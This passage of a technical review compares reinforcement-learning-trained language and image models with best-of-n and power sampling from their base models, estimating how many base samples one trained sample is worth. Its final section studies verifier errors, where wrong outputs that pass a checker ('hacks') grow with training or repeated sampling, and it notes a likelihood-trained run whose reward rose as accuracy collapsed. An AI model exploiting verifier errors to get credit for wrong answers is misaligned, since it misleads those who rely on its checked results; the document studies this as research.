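In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the original settings on harder problems. They trained three base models with GRPO and limited every method to 8,192 tokens per output. The table shows pass@1 in percent. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6.

| Benchmark and base model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Trained model |
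|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling, which is 18% to 27% of the gain from training. On AIME, it beat ordinary sampling in one of four comparisons, where it only matched greedy decoding. With power sampling, more AIME outputs lacked a final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%) and more got stuck in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%). Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable outputs will tend to produce it.

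Even on MATH-500, power sampling improved reliability rather than coverage. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

Gains from power sampling look larger when the comparison is with sampling at a high temperature. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% on MATH500 with ordinary decoding, 63.1% at a temperature of 0.25, and 70.6% with Power-SMC, a later sampler that targets the same power distribution with less compute. Lowering the temperature alone therefore supplied about three quarters of the improvement, with almost no extra compute.

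Talwar and colleagues also found that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution. In theory, Metropolis–Hastings gets there if it runs long enough, but over 400 steps with a large α, it accepted almost only more probable versions and then stalled. Power-SMC keeps many partial outputs in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. It started with 64, but the outputs that survived to the end descended from only six distinct beginnings.

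They concluded that both samplers search for probable text, and they tested this with a form of best-of-n that generates 16 outputs in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them to get back to 16. On MATH500 it came within a point of Power-SMC for all three models, for example 70.0% against 70.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 1.5 to 3.2 points worse than Power-SMC, but plain best-of-n did slightly better than Power-SMC for every model.

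Most of the benefit of power sampling thus seems to come from best-of-n with the model's own probability as the selector. Talwar and colleagues didn't include an RLVR-trained model or measure the accuracy of the original MCMC sampler, so we can't tell from their results how much of RLVR's gain this kind of selection accounts for.

### Training on likelihood instead of correctness

Power sampling's weak results may be due to a poor sampler, and training can remove that possible cause. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) ran the same reinforcement learning program with two rewards. One run rewarded correct final answers, and the other rewarded each output with its log-probability under the model from before this training, so that the model learned to write outputs that were already probable.

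The team started from instruction-tuned models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on competition mathematics, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 1,000 steps on a harder collection. The table shows pass@1 in percent, and the "best" columns use the checkpoint chosen by early stopping. Beam search is a standard way to look for a model's most probable output.

| Benchmark and model | Base | Power sampling | Beam search | Likelihood reward, best | Likelihood reward, last | Correctness reward, best |
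|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 38.2 | 46.3 | 44.8 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.3 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.8 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 29.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 24.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

On MATH-500, searching for probable outputs sometimes did as well as training on correct answers, and for Qwen2.5-3B beam search did better. On the harder competitions, neither search method beat the base model by more than half a point. Training on likelihood helped there for a while, with about 40% of the correctness reward's improvement on AIME 2024, but then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse means measuring accuracy on questions with known answers, which again requires a verifier.

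The collapse happens because each additional token multiplies an output's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short outputs tend to be more probable. Suppose a 500-token solution has an average token probability of 0.9 and a 10-token reply has an average of 0.5. The solution's probability is about e^(−53) and the reply's is about e^(−7), so a model trained on likelihood learns to give the short reply.

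Mittal and colleagues confirmed this by making every output the same length during training. The collapse disappeared, and the final Llama model scored 44.5% on MATH-500 instead of 1.9%. In the runs that collapsed, the training reward kept rising as accuracy fell, so the optimisation was working but the reward was a bad target.

Their figures for power sampling are probably too low. With α = 1, the power distribution is the base model's own, so the sampler should match the base model's accuracy. In their tables, it scored 47.7% against the base model's 58.3% for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, and 22.4% against 29.5% for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. Some part of the sampler or its settings therefore lowered accuracy even without sharpening. This weakens their evidence against power sampling on AIME, although Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with separate code.

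Talwar and colleagues trained models towards the power distribution itself. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and a reward of (α − 1)·ln B(y), where B(y) is the base model's probability for output y, the optimum of KL-penalised training is proportional to B(y)^α. The results varied by model:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best result of any method on either. A low temperature alone gave 75.4% and 35.1%. The paper's text claims that plain best-of-n did better than this model on GPQA, but its own table gives best-of-n only 36.5%.
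- Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 43.6% on MATH500, which was 3 points below Power-SMC.
- Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training collapsed to very short outputs, as in the runs by Mittal and colleagues.

Milder sharpening with α = 1.5 raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@k at large k, so sharpening doesn't always narrow coverage. Stronger sharpening lowered it.

### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

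Zhang and colleagues next measured how much of the trained model is needed to produce its gain. Their decoder, RL-REPLACE, runs the base and trained models on the same text and compares their most likely tokens at each position. If the tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual; otherwise, the decoder writes the trained model's token.

The main test ran Qwen3-4B-Base, its GRPO-trained version and the RL-REPLACE decoder on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 outputs per problem. Pass@1 was 10.00% for the base model, 19.32% for the trained model and 18.44% for RL-REPLACE. The decoder recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77.0% to 108.6%) and took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. On MATH-500 it recovered 106.6% of the gain for this pair, 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

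A borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it. RL-REPLACE's outputs averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost double the base model's 3,248. One AIME 2025 problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers in a given range that satisfy an equation. The solutions fall into two families. In one output, the decoder counted 51 pairs in the first and 67 in the second, for a total of 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading, but the decoder used the trained model's token, "Wait". It then checked for overlap, found that one pair belonged to both families and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model failed this problem in all 16 attempts, and RL-REPLACE solved it in 10.

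Most borrowed tokens look much less important. In 38 successful outputs on problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements only changed wording. Opening and pause words such as "Wait", together with the prefix "Re", made up 2.6% of the replacements.

The base model's uncertainty largely predicts where the trained model will disagree with it. A classifier that saw only features of the base model, such as the probability of its top token, identified the 10% of positions where the two models differed most with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But knowing where to intervene wasn't enough to improve accuracy. Power sampling only at the positions the classifier selected gave a pass@1 of 9.84%, no better than the base model's.

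Simple rules for inserting "Wait" also failed. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per output and the base model 0.3 times, so one rule forced "Wait" wherever the base model started a heading straight after a formula. Accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 outputs with six or more insertions were wrong. The benefit therefore depends on choosing the right token for the text so far, and only the trained model could do that among the methods tested.

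### The opening word

Every RL-REPLACE output on AIME began with "Alright", because the trained model almost always opens that way. Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with this word and continue without the trained model. Pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 13.23%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. Tokens borrowed later in the output added another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6).

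The 35% figure is rough. Forcing the opening "Alright, I" scored 11.61%, or 17% of the gain, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. "Alright" may also fix a formatting problem. In 43% of the decoder's outputs, it replaced the word "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat format instead of starting a solution.

Another control kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's most likely token at the same positions of disagreement. It scored 14.74%, so sampling less randomly at those positions explains little of the later gain. Most of that gain comes from the trained model's particular token choices.

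Someone who knows the word "Alright" can force it without the trained model, but the team found it by looking at the trained model's outputs. Nothing from the base model indicated that "Alright" was a better opening than its own.

### Evidence from inside the models

Borrowed tokens can carry specific content. In one AIME problem, the base model's most likely token was 2, but the trained model's was 4, which the rules of the problem required. RL-REPLACE therefore can't show whether the base model could have done the same reasoning if it had been told only what kind of step to take.

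Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by changing the base model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Their method has three steps:

1. They grouped sentences from each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, according to the activations they produced.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its activations.
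3. The base model then wrote a solution. Wherever the two models' predicted next tokens differed, the trained model's activations determined the category, and the corresponding vector steered the base model.

Steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. For four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, steering recovered 11% of the gap on average and almost none for the two smallest.

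This contrast agrees with the wider coverage that Yue and colleagues found after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Imitation seems to add ways of reasoning that the base model lacks, whereas reinforcement learning mostly changes when the model uses the ones it has. The trained model can choose from at most 15 fixed vectors, so it can't pass a number or an answer to the base model. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the borrowed-token tests that the base model can carry out the steps.

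The test still depends on the trained model, which determined when to steer and supplied the tokens that the vectors were trained to predict. For each pair of models, Venhoff and colleagues also made three sets of vectors and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of problems, which may favour the method slightly.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested OLMo-2-1B on school mathematics at 13 checkpoints saved between training steps 200 and 2,600. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's activations. For one type of error, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. AUROC was equally flat for the other two types.

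Probes trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones served as a check that probing could detect a change if there was one. They reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token but stayed near chance on the reasoning steps. This suggests that training changed how the model states its answer more than how it represents errors while reasoning.

This is weaker evidence than the steering experiment. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The first checkpoint comes from step 200, so the study would miss any change in the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Pass@1 also rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement for an internal change to explain. Bangera and Gupta take the rise in pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9% as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but that rise amounts to three of the 128 test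 problems and can't establish what the model knew before training.

### Which claim survives which test

The table sorts the results by claim. "Partly" means that the test recovered some of the gain under some conditions.

| Test | Sparse in tokens | Recoverable from the base model alone | Equivalent to more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | Not tested | Partly on MATH-500, no on AIME | Not tested |
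| Training on likelihood | Not tested | Partly, if stopped before the collapse | Not tested |
| Borrowed tokens | Yes | No, the trained model chooses them | Only at large k, with a perfect selector |
| Forced opening word | Partly | Partly, once someone knows the word | Not tested |
| Steering vectors | Yes, for models trained with reinforcement learning | No, the trained model chooses when to steer | Not tested |
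| Error probes | Weak support | Not tested | Not tested |

Sparsity has the best support, but it doesn't determine how many base outputs one trained output is worth. An RL-REPLACE output contains about 250 borrowed tokens. Each differs from the base model's first choice, so the base model gives it a probability of at most 50%. The chance that the base model would make all 250 choices is below 1 in 10^75. Most of these choices are only rewording, so the base model doesn't need to match them all. If two matter and the base model makes each of them 20% of the time, it needs about 25 attempts per success. If five matter, it needs about 3,100, though fewer than 3% of the output's tokens matter in either case.

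Drawing more samples from the base model can match the trained model even where sharper sampling can't, because a verifier can pick out a correct output to which the base model assigns low probability. With 256 attempts per AIME problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 61.6% of the problems and its trained version solved 61.4%, although power sampling had recovered no consistent gain on the same competition. More samples can therefore replace training here if the user can recognise a correct answer, but sharper sampling isn't a substitute for users without that ability.

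RL-REPLACE solved 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, 6.1 points more than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and 5.9 points more than the base model (−0.3 to 10.7, which just includes zero). Variety may be part of the explanation. Among 16 outputs to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, RL-REPLACE 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole output, with the trained model picked 92% of the time, gave 61.45%, no better than the trained model alone. The advantage therefore came from combining the two models within an output.

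These results suggest that the trained model's choices don't have to reduce coverage. The loss that Yue and colleagues found may come largely from the trained model writing every token itself, which makes its outputs more alike. The comparison uses equal numbers of attempts, but each RL-REPLACE attempt takes more compute because it has to run both models for every token.

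## Measured exchange rates between trained samples and base samples

The exchange rate N* is the smallest n at which best-of-n sampling from the base model is as accurate as one output from the trained model. Comparing the two models' pass@k curves shows whether the base model catches up, but doesn't give N*. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured N* directly for text-to-image models. Two studies of language models were not designed to measure N*, but they allow rougher estimates.

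### The image study

The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. The trained model was a public version of it trained with Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to image generators. The reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image shows the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Training raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95.

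Bhatnagar compared the two models on 398 new prompts worded like GenEval's, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". Of these, 258 described harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector can recognise, and 140 described everyday objects that it can't. Each model drew at least 32 images per prompt. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it. One judge was a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture, and the other was an object detector followed by fixed rules. Three people not involved in designing the study also labelled some images for every prompt.

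Choices such as the sampling settings and the number of images could favour either model, so Bhatnagar fixed them in a written plan before generating any test images. The plan, which also named a single main test, was a time-stamped entry in a private repository, a weaker safeguard than a public registration. It didn't cover the three human checks. Bhatnagar decided on the first after seeing the main result and wrote a separate plan for each of the other two.

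A single base image was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, and a single trained image for 68.0%. With a perfect selector, the base model needed N* = 7.5 images per prompt (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0) to match one trained image. N* is fractional because Bhatnagar interpolated between the points on either side of the crossing.

Other models, prompts and judges gave different rates:

| Comparison, with a perfect selector | N* |
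|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.5 |
| Only the detector judge has to pass an image | 6.3 |
| Only the vision-language judge has to pass an image | 4.0 |
| Objects that the reward's detector knows | 6.3 |
| Objects that it doesn't know | 22.4 |
| The 156 prompts that were hard for either model | 12.2 |
| Version trained with DiffusionNFT, another method | 5.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev, another base model, and its trained version | 6.4 |
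| Version trained to draw a requested text | 3.3 |

One base image was correct for 67.1% of the prompts with unfamiliar objects, and one trained image for 92.8%. The base model's curve is almost flat near the top of the scale, so the model needs many more images to gain the last few points. The value of 22.4 therefore doesn't mean that training helped most on unfamiliar objects.

The rate also depends on how a user runs the base model. Image generators usually apply guidance, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely but runs the network twice per step. The DiffusionNFT version doesn't need guidance, so each of its images takes half the compute. One of them was worth 5.2 images from the base model with guidance. Without guidance, the base model uses the same compute per image, but 32 of its images weren't enough to match one DiffusionNFT image.

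### The rate depends on what the prompt asks for

About a fifth of the prompts specified that one object should be left of, right of, above or below another. Nearly all of the trained model's lasting advantage came from these prompts.

| Prompts | One base image correct | One trained image correct | N*, perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of object, each with a number | 9.9% | 16.1% | 1.7 |
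| Three objects | 74.3% | 82.9% | 1.7 |
| Three objects, each with a colour | 15.1% | 46.0% | 5.5 |
| Two objects with colours and a position | 14.2% | 73.4% | above 32 |
| All prompts without a position | 47.5% | 65.5% | 3.9 |
| All prompts with a position | 16.1% | 78.0% | above 32 |

The base model's success rate on a type of prompt doesn't predict the exchange rate. The base model was weak both at drawing set numbers of two kinds of object and at placing coloured objects, but one trained image was worth fewer than two base images on the first task and more than 32 on the second. Bhatnagar suggests this may be because Flow-GRPO's training prompts asked for a count of only one kind of object at a time, but didn't test it.

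Human judgments showed the same split between position prompts and other prompts. In one check, a person looked through up to eight base images for each prompt until one was correct. On prompts without a position, the first three base images included a correct one 76.2% of the time, about the same as the 75.9% accuracy of one trained image. On position prompts, eight base images included a correct one 51.9% of the time, while one trained image was correct 92.4% of the time.

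This procedure slightly favours the base model, because a labeller who sometimes passes a wrong image has up to eight chances to do so. That bias could not plausibly explain the trained model's 40-point lead on position prompts.

Over all 398 prompts, the best of eight base images and a single trained image both scored 79.1%. This exchange rate of eight describes few of the prompts, because it combines a rate of about three on some with a rate far above eight on position prompts. A benchmark with twice as many position prompts would therefore give a much higher N* for the same two models.

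### Selectors that people can run

Nobody has a perfect selector in practice, so for the main test Bhatnagar used a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters as the selector and asked it one yes-or-no question about each image. The selector and the judges were always different models.

Best-of-16 from the base model was then correct for 58.8% of the prompts, 9.3 points below one trained image (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Best-of-32 reached only 60.3%, so with this selector, up to 32 base images did not match one trained image. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of the prompts, so for 16.8% of the prompts the selector chose an incorrect image when a correct one was available.

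People saw a smaller gap than the automatic judges did, 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another, because the judges make different mistakes on the two models' images. In the second check, a selector almost five times as large cut the gap to 2.3 points, and the interval included zero. On average over all sets of 16 images, however, the automatic judges scored the larger selector less than one point above the smaller one.

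Rendering requested text is the exception, because a user can run the check that supplied the reward. A program can read the text in an image and compare it with the words in the prompt. With that program as the selector, the base model needed 5.6 images to match the trained model, compared with 3.3 with a perfect selector. This case is closer than the main comparison to code with unit tests or mathematics with a known answer.

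### A test of the single odds factor

At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, the odds of success rise by the same factor on every prompt. Bhatnagar tested this by comparing the base and trained models' success rates on each prompt, using 32 images from each model. The log-odds rose by 1.80 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 6.

The prompts varied widely around this average. If a single factor applied to every prompt, sampling noise would explain all of the variation between them, but it couldn't explain 69% of it. The increase was also larger where the base model was weaker.

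A uniform odds factor of 6 predicts that one trained image is correct 61.5% of the time and that the exchange rate is 4.5. The measured values were 68.0% and 7.2. This test used the base model's default guidance, which gives an exchange rate of 7.2 instead of 7.5. A uniform factor of 6 could not produce the measured rate on any mixture of prompts, because the equivalent n on a single prompt never exceeds the odds factor.

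Part of the mismatch comes from how Bhatnagar estimated the factor. In simulations where a single factor was exactly right, the same method still underestimated the trained model's accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with the 6.5 points observed. A different method, which fits the factor to match the 68.0%, gives about 10.5. The variation between prompts is better evidence against a single factor because it doesn't depend on getting the average right.

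Flow-GRPO also departs from the theory's assumptions. It applies the KL penalty at each step of generating an image instead of to the finished image, its reward gives partial credit, and its training stops before the optimum. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the theorem's optimum is a useful ideal. It does show that this training raised the odds most on questions the base model often gets wrong, whereas best-of-n, for a given n, raises them most on questions the base model often gets right.

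### Prompts that only one model solved

A prompt has an exchange rate only if the base model can solve it at some n. Bhatnagar drew up to 128 images per prompt from each model and had a person check every prompt that the judges counted as solved by only one model.

| Outcome within 128 tries | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 362 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 20 |
| Only the base model solved it | 3 |
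| Neither solved it | 13 |

A second labeller read some colours and counts differently. After the labellers agreed on written rules for those cases, the split was 20 to 5.

Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries on each of the 20 prompts, and it solved 10. Eight of the ten unsolved prompts asked for both a position and unusual colours. The base model's success rate on each of these ten is probably below 0.3%. People checked only images that the automatic judges had passed, so the base model may have solved more than 10.

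These counts differ in direction from those of Wu and colleagues, whose trained language models all lost more questions than they gained. But Wu and colleagues usually drew far more outputs per question. Bhatnagar's follow-up also gave extra tries only to the base model, so it could only reduce the number of questions counted in the trained model's favor.

The image curves didn't cross within the range tested. The trained model's lead in pass@k fell from 26.8 points at one image to 11.8 at 32, and on the hard prompts it was still 14.1 points at 128. Bhatnagar notes that concurrent work by Wang and Ying found that the gains of trained versions of the same base model shrank or reversed at large N when the evaluation metric was also used to choose the image.

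### Two trained attempts against sixteen base attempts

In *KARL* (2026), a team at Databricks trained agents to answer questions by searching large document collections. The base model was GLM 4.5 Air, an open language model that had already been post-trained. One version, KARL-TREC, trained for three rounds on questions like those in TREC-Biogen, a set of 65 biomedical questions that each require a report drawing on many research abstracts. Its score on that set rose from 66.0 to 85.0.

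TREC-Biogen reports get a graded score based on how many of the expected facts they contain, so the team used max@k, the average best score among k attempts. After three rounds, one attempt by the trained model matched the best of 8 attempts by the base model. The best of two trained attempts scored higher than the best of 16 base attempts.

The team argues that sharpening would raise max@1 but barely change max@k at large k. Max@k rose at every k they measured, so they conclude that training also taught the model to solve new problems.

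A constant exchange rate predicts nearly the same numbers. If one trained attempt is distributed exactly like the best of 8 base attempts, then the best of two trained attempts is distributed like the best of 16 base attempts, and the two scores should be equal. The trained model's best of two could be evidence of something more only to the extent that it exceeded the base model's max@16, and with 65 questions a small excess could be chance. Bhatnagar measured the same proportionality on images, where one trained sample matched 7.5 base samples and two matched 15.6.

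Sixteen attempts is also too few to test the claim about large k, because Yue and colleagues' base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models. The ideal trained model in the theory outperforms the base model at every k, even though it only moves probability between outputs the base model can already produce.

As a second piece of evidence, the team tracked individual training questions for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which an agent has to identify something that fits several clues. They gave each model 16 attempts per question and sorted the questions by how many attempts succeeded. Of the questions that the base model failed all 16 times, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. Of the questions that the base model solved every time, 6.4% dropped to partial success after training and none dropped to zero.

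Some of this movement would happen without any training. A base model that solves a question 5% of the time can easily fail all 16 attempts in one run and solve it in the next. Rerunning the base model on the questions it failed would show how much of the 37.2% is luck. If training multiplied the odds of success on a question with a 5% pass rate by 6, the pass rate would rise to 24%, and 16 attempts would almost always include a success. Sharpening alone would then move the question out of the unsolved group.

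Before training, the team removed questions with no successes and questions with only successes. Any real progress on the questions with no successes must therefore have carried over from training on other questions, as it did in Wang and colleagues' chains of operations.

The Databricks team also tested a way of combining attempts without a perfect selector, in which a model reads all the reports and writes a single answer from them. With 20 attempts on TREC-Biogen, the version of KARL trained on both tasks scored 86.7, 5.9 points more than the base model with the same procedure. The base model therefore scored about 80.8 with 20 attempts, close to the 80.2 that this version of KARL scored with one. With this procedure, it took up to 20 base attempts to match one trained attempt.

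### A rate for competition mathematics

For a language model with a pass/fail verifier, it is tempting to calculate the exchange rate from two published accuracies. Zhang and colleagues report a pass@1 of 10.00% for Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems and 19.32% for its GRPO-trained version. If every problem were equally hard, the number of base outputs worth one trained output would be

n = ln(1 − 0.1932) / ln(1 − 0.1000) = 2.0.

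In their larger run, with 512 outputs per problem, the base model's pass@1 was 10.26% and its pass@4 was 20.79%, while the trained model's pass@1 was 19.77%. Interpolating between the base model's two scores, on a logarithmic scale for the number of outputs, suggests that it needs about 3.5 outputs to match the trained model's pass@1, so N* is about 4 instead of 2.

The formula fails here, as it did for Codex's average score, because the problems differ in difficulty. If the base model solved every problem 10.26% of the time, four attempts would solve 35% of them and 16 attempts 82%. The measured figures were 21% and 31%. A model that always solved 10% of the problems and never solved the rest would have the same pass@1, but it would never reach 19%, however many attempts it made.

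The error always runs in the same direction. For a given average pass rate, unequal difficulty can only lower the base model's pass@n when n is above 1, so the formula gives a lower bound on N*. The gap was larger still in the other comparisons:

| Models and test | One base output | One trained output | n if all questions were alike | Measured N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10.3% | 19.8% | 2.0 | about 3.5 |
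| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 19.8% | 28.3% | 1.5 | about 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, images | 41.2% | 68.0% | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, images | 46.0% | 70.3% | 2.0 | 6.4 |

Calculating an exchange rate requires the base model's measured curve on the same questions. Even then, the AIME values are rough because the 4B base model's score varied from run to run.

The next table uses the same data to show how many base outputs match the pass@k of k trained outputs for k > 1, again by interpolation between the published points.

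| Trained outputs | Equal base outputs, Qwen3-4B | Base outputs per trained output, Qwen3-4B | Equal base outputs, Qwen3-8B | Base outputs per trained output, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 3.3 | 26 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 41 | 2.6 | 63 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 122 | 1.9 | 120 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 181 | 1.4 | 152 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 251 | 1.0 | 231 | 0.9 |

As the number of attempts grows, the value of each trained output from the 4B model falls from 3.5 base outputs to 1. The 8B model's rate first rises and then falls below 1. The ideal trained model's rate, by contrast, rose. We would expect a falling rate if training had lowered the pass rate on some of the hard problems.

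Bhatnagar and the Databricks team found that two trained samples were worth about twice as many base samples as one trained sample. This is weak evidence about larger numbers of samples, because the 4B model also looked nearly proportional up to four outputs but had lost its whole advantage by 256.

### Samples and compute

N* counts outputs, but outputs differ in length. Zhang and colleagues' trained 4B model wrote about twice as many tokens per output as its base model, so an exchange rate of 3.5 in outputs is about 1.75 in tokens.

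The crossover also comes earlier when the models are compared at equal tokens, which gives the base model twice as many outputs. The trained model solved 39.4% of the AIME problems with 16 outputs, and the base model would solve roughly 37% with 32. With 64 outputs, the trained model solved 51.9%, while the base model solved 52.5% with 128. The two were therefore about level at 64 trained outputs, whereas with equal numbers of outputs they were not level until 256.

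Some argue more broadly that most of the gains language models have made from reinforcement learning come from longer reasoning. OpenAI's published AIME results for o1 are the main evidence. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times more per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, ten times more training compute raises accuracy about as much as three times more reasoning. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so these ratios are estimated from the chart.

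If the argument is right, an exchange rate in outputs credits training with a gain that comes partly from extra computation on every question. Still, users may not have been able to get the same gain without training. The 4B base model had the same 8,192-token limit as its trained version but on average stopped well short of it. Training changed, among other things, the model's ability to make use of a longer output.

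Length can't explain every gain, either. In the image study, one trained image took as much compute to generate as one base image and was still worth 7.5 of them. On BrowseComp-Plus, the median search length in the Databricks team's training data fell from 50 steps with the base model to 20 after the first round of training. KARL cost less per question than its base model and scored about 6 points higher across six benchmarks.

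Bhatnagar calculated how many prompts a service has to answer before one-time training takes less total compute than repeated sampling. Generating one image took 1.75 seconds on an A100, a common data-centre chip, and best-of-16 with the practical selector took 28.7 seconds, so training saves about 27 seconds per prompt. At that rate, the service recovers each 1,000 GPU-hours of training (3.6 million seconds) after about 134,000 prompts.

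The owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimates that training took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Compared with best-of-16 sampling, the trained model would break even, saving as much compute as its training used, after about 267,000 prompts. A newer method reaches a similar GenEval score in about 90 hours on a faster chip, and Bhatnagar estimates that it would break even with best-of-16 after about 36,000 prompts. A perfect selector would need only four images on prompts that don't specify position. Compared with best-of-4, training would save only 5.4 seconds per prompt, so 1,000 GPU-hours of training would take about 665,000 prompts to break even.

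### What carries over from images to text

The 7.5 figure comes from one image generator, one set of prompts and one pair of judges. The prompts use the same templates as the reward that trained the model, which may favour the trained model. Two people supplied nearly all the labels in the human checks. The study provides no evidence that 7.5, or any similar figure, applies to language models.

Some of the study's findings follow from arithmetic and apply to any model with a pass/fail check. The simple formula underestimates N* when questions differ in difficulty, and N* depends on a benchmark's mix of questions. The split between position prompts and the rest also likely has a counterpart in text, since a base language model succeeds every few attempts on some tasks and almost never on others. One task where it almost never succeeds is the chain of ten sums, where one trained output was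 worth about 225,000 base outputs.

Training affects image and text generation at different stages. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps (40 in this study). On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, Bhatnagar let the trained model do the first 8 steps and the base model the other 32, and 89% of the gain remained. In the reverse order, with the base model first, only 30% remained. The early steps fix the layout of the image, which position prompts test.

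In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, forcing the trained model's first word recovered only 35% of the gain on AIME, and later choices accounted for most of the rest. A long solution can go wrong at many points, so the exchange rate for text can grow with the number of steps a problem needs. The image study can't measure that effect, because the layout determines most of the outcome at the start.

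## Whether equal sample counts mean equal exploitation of verifier errors

The exchange rates measured so far, such as about 3.5 for competition mathematics and 7.5 for images, compare correct outputs. Wrong outputs that the verifier accepts may have a very different rate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call these outputs hacks and their proportion among accepted outputs the hacked share. On a single question, best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalised optimum both keep the hacked share the same as in the base model. Real training can raise it sharply, and so can best-of-n on questions the model can't solve.

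### Wrong passes under repeated sampling

Suppose a selector returns the first output that passes the verifier. If 5% of the base model's answers to a question are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass, one in six accepted answers is wrong, whether the user allows 10 attempts or 10,000.

Across a set of questions, more attempts raise the hacked share. The table is for a hypothetical base model that answers half of the questions correctly 50% of the time, never answers the other half correctly, and writes a wrong answer that passes the verifier 0.1% of the time on every question.

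| Attempts per question | Questions with an accepted answer | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 55% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 39% |

After ten attempts, nearly every question that the model can solve has an accepted answer, so almost all further passes are hacks on the half it can't solve. Repeated sampling therefore exploits verifier errors too, but the base model's error rates determine how much. Training might also change the ratio of hacks to correct answers on a single question, though researchers were already debating this in 2022.

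### The debate over training and filtering

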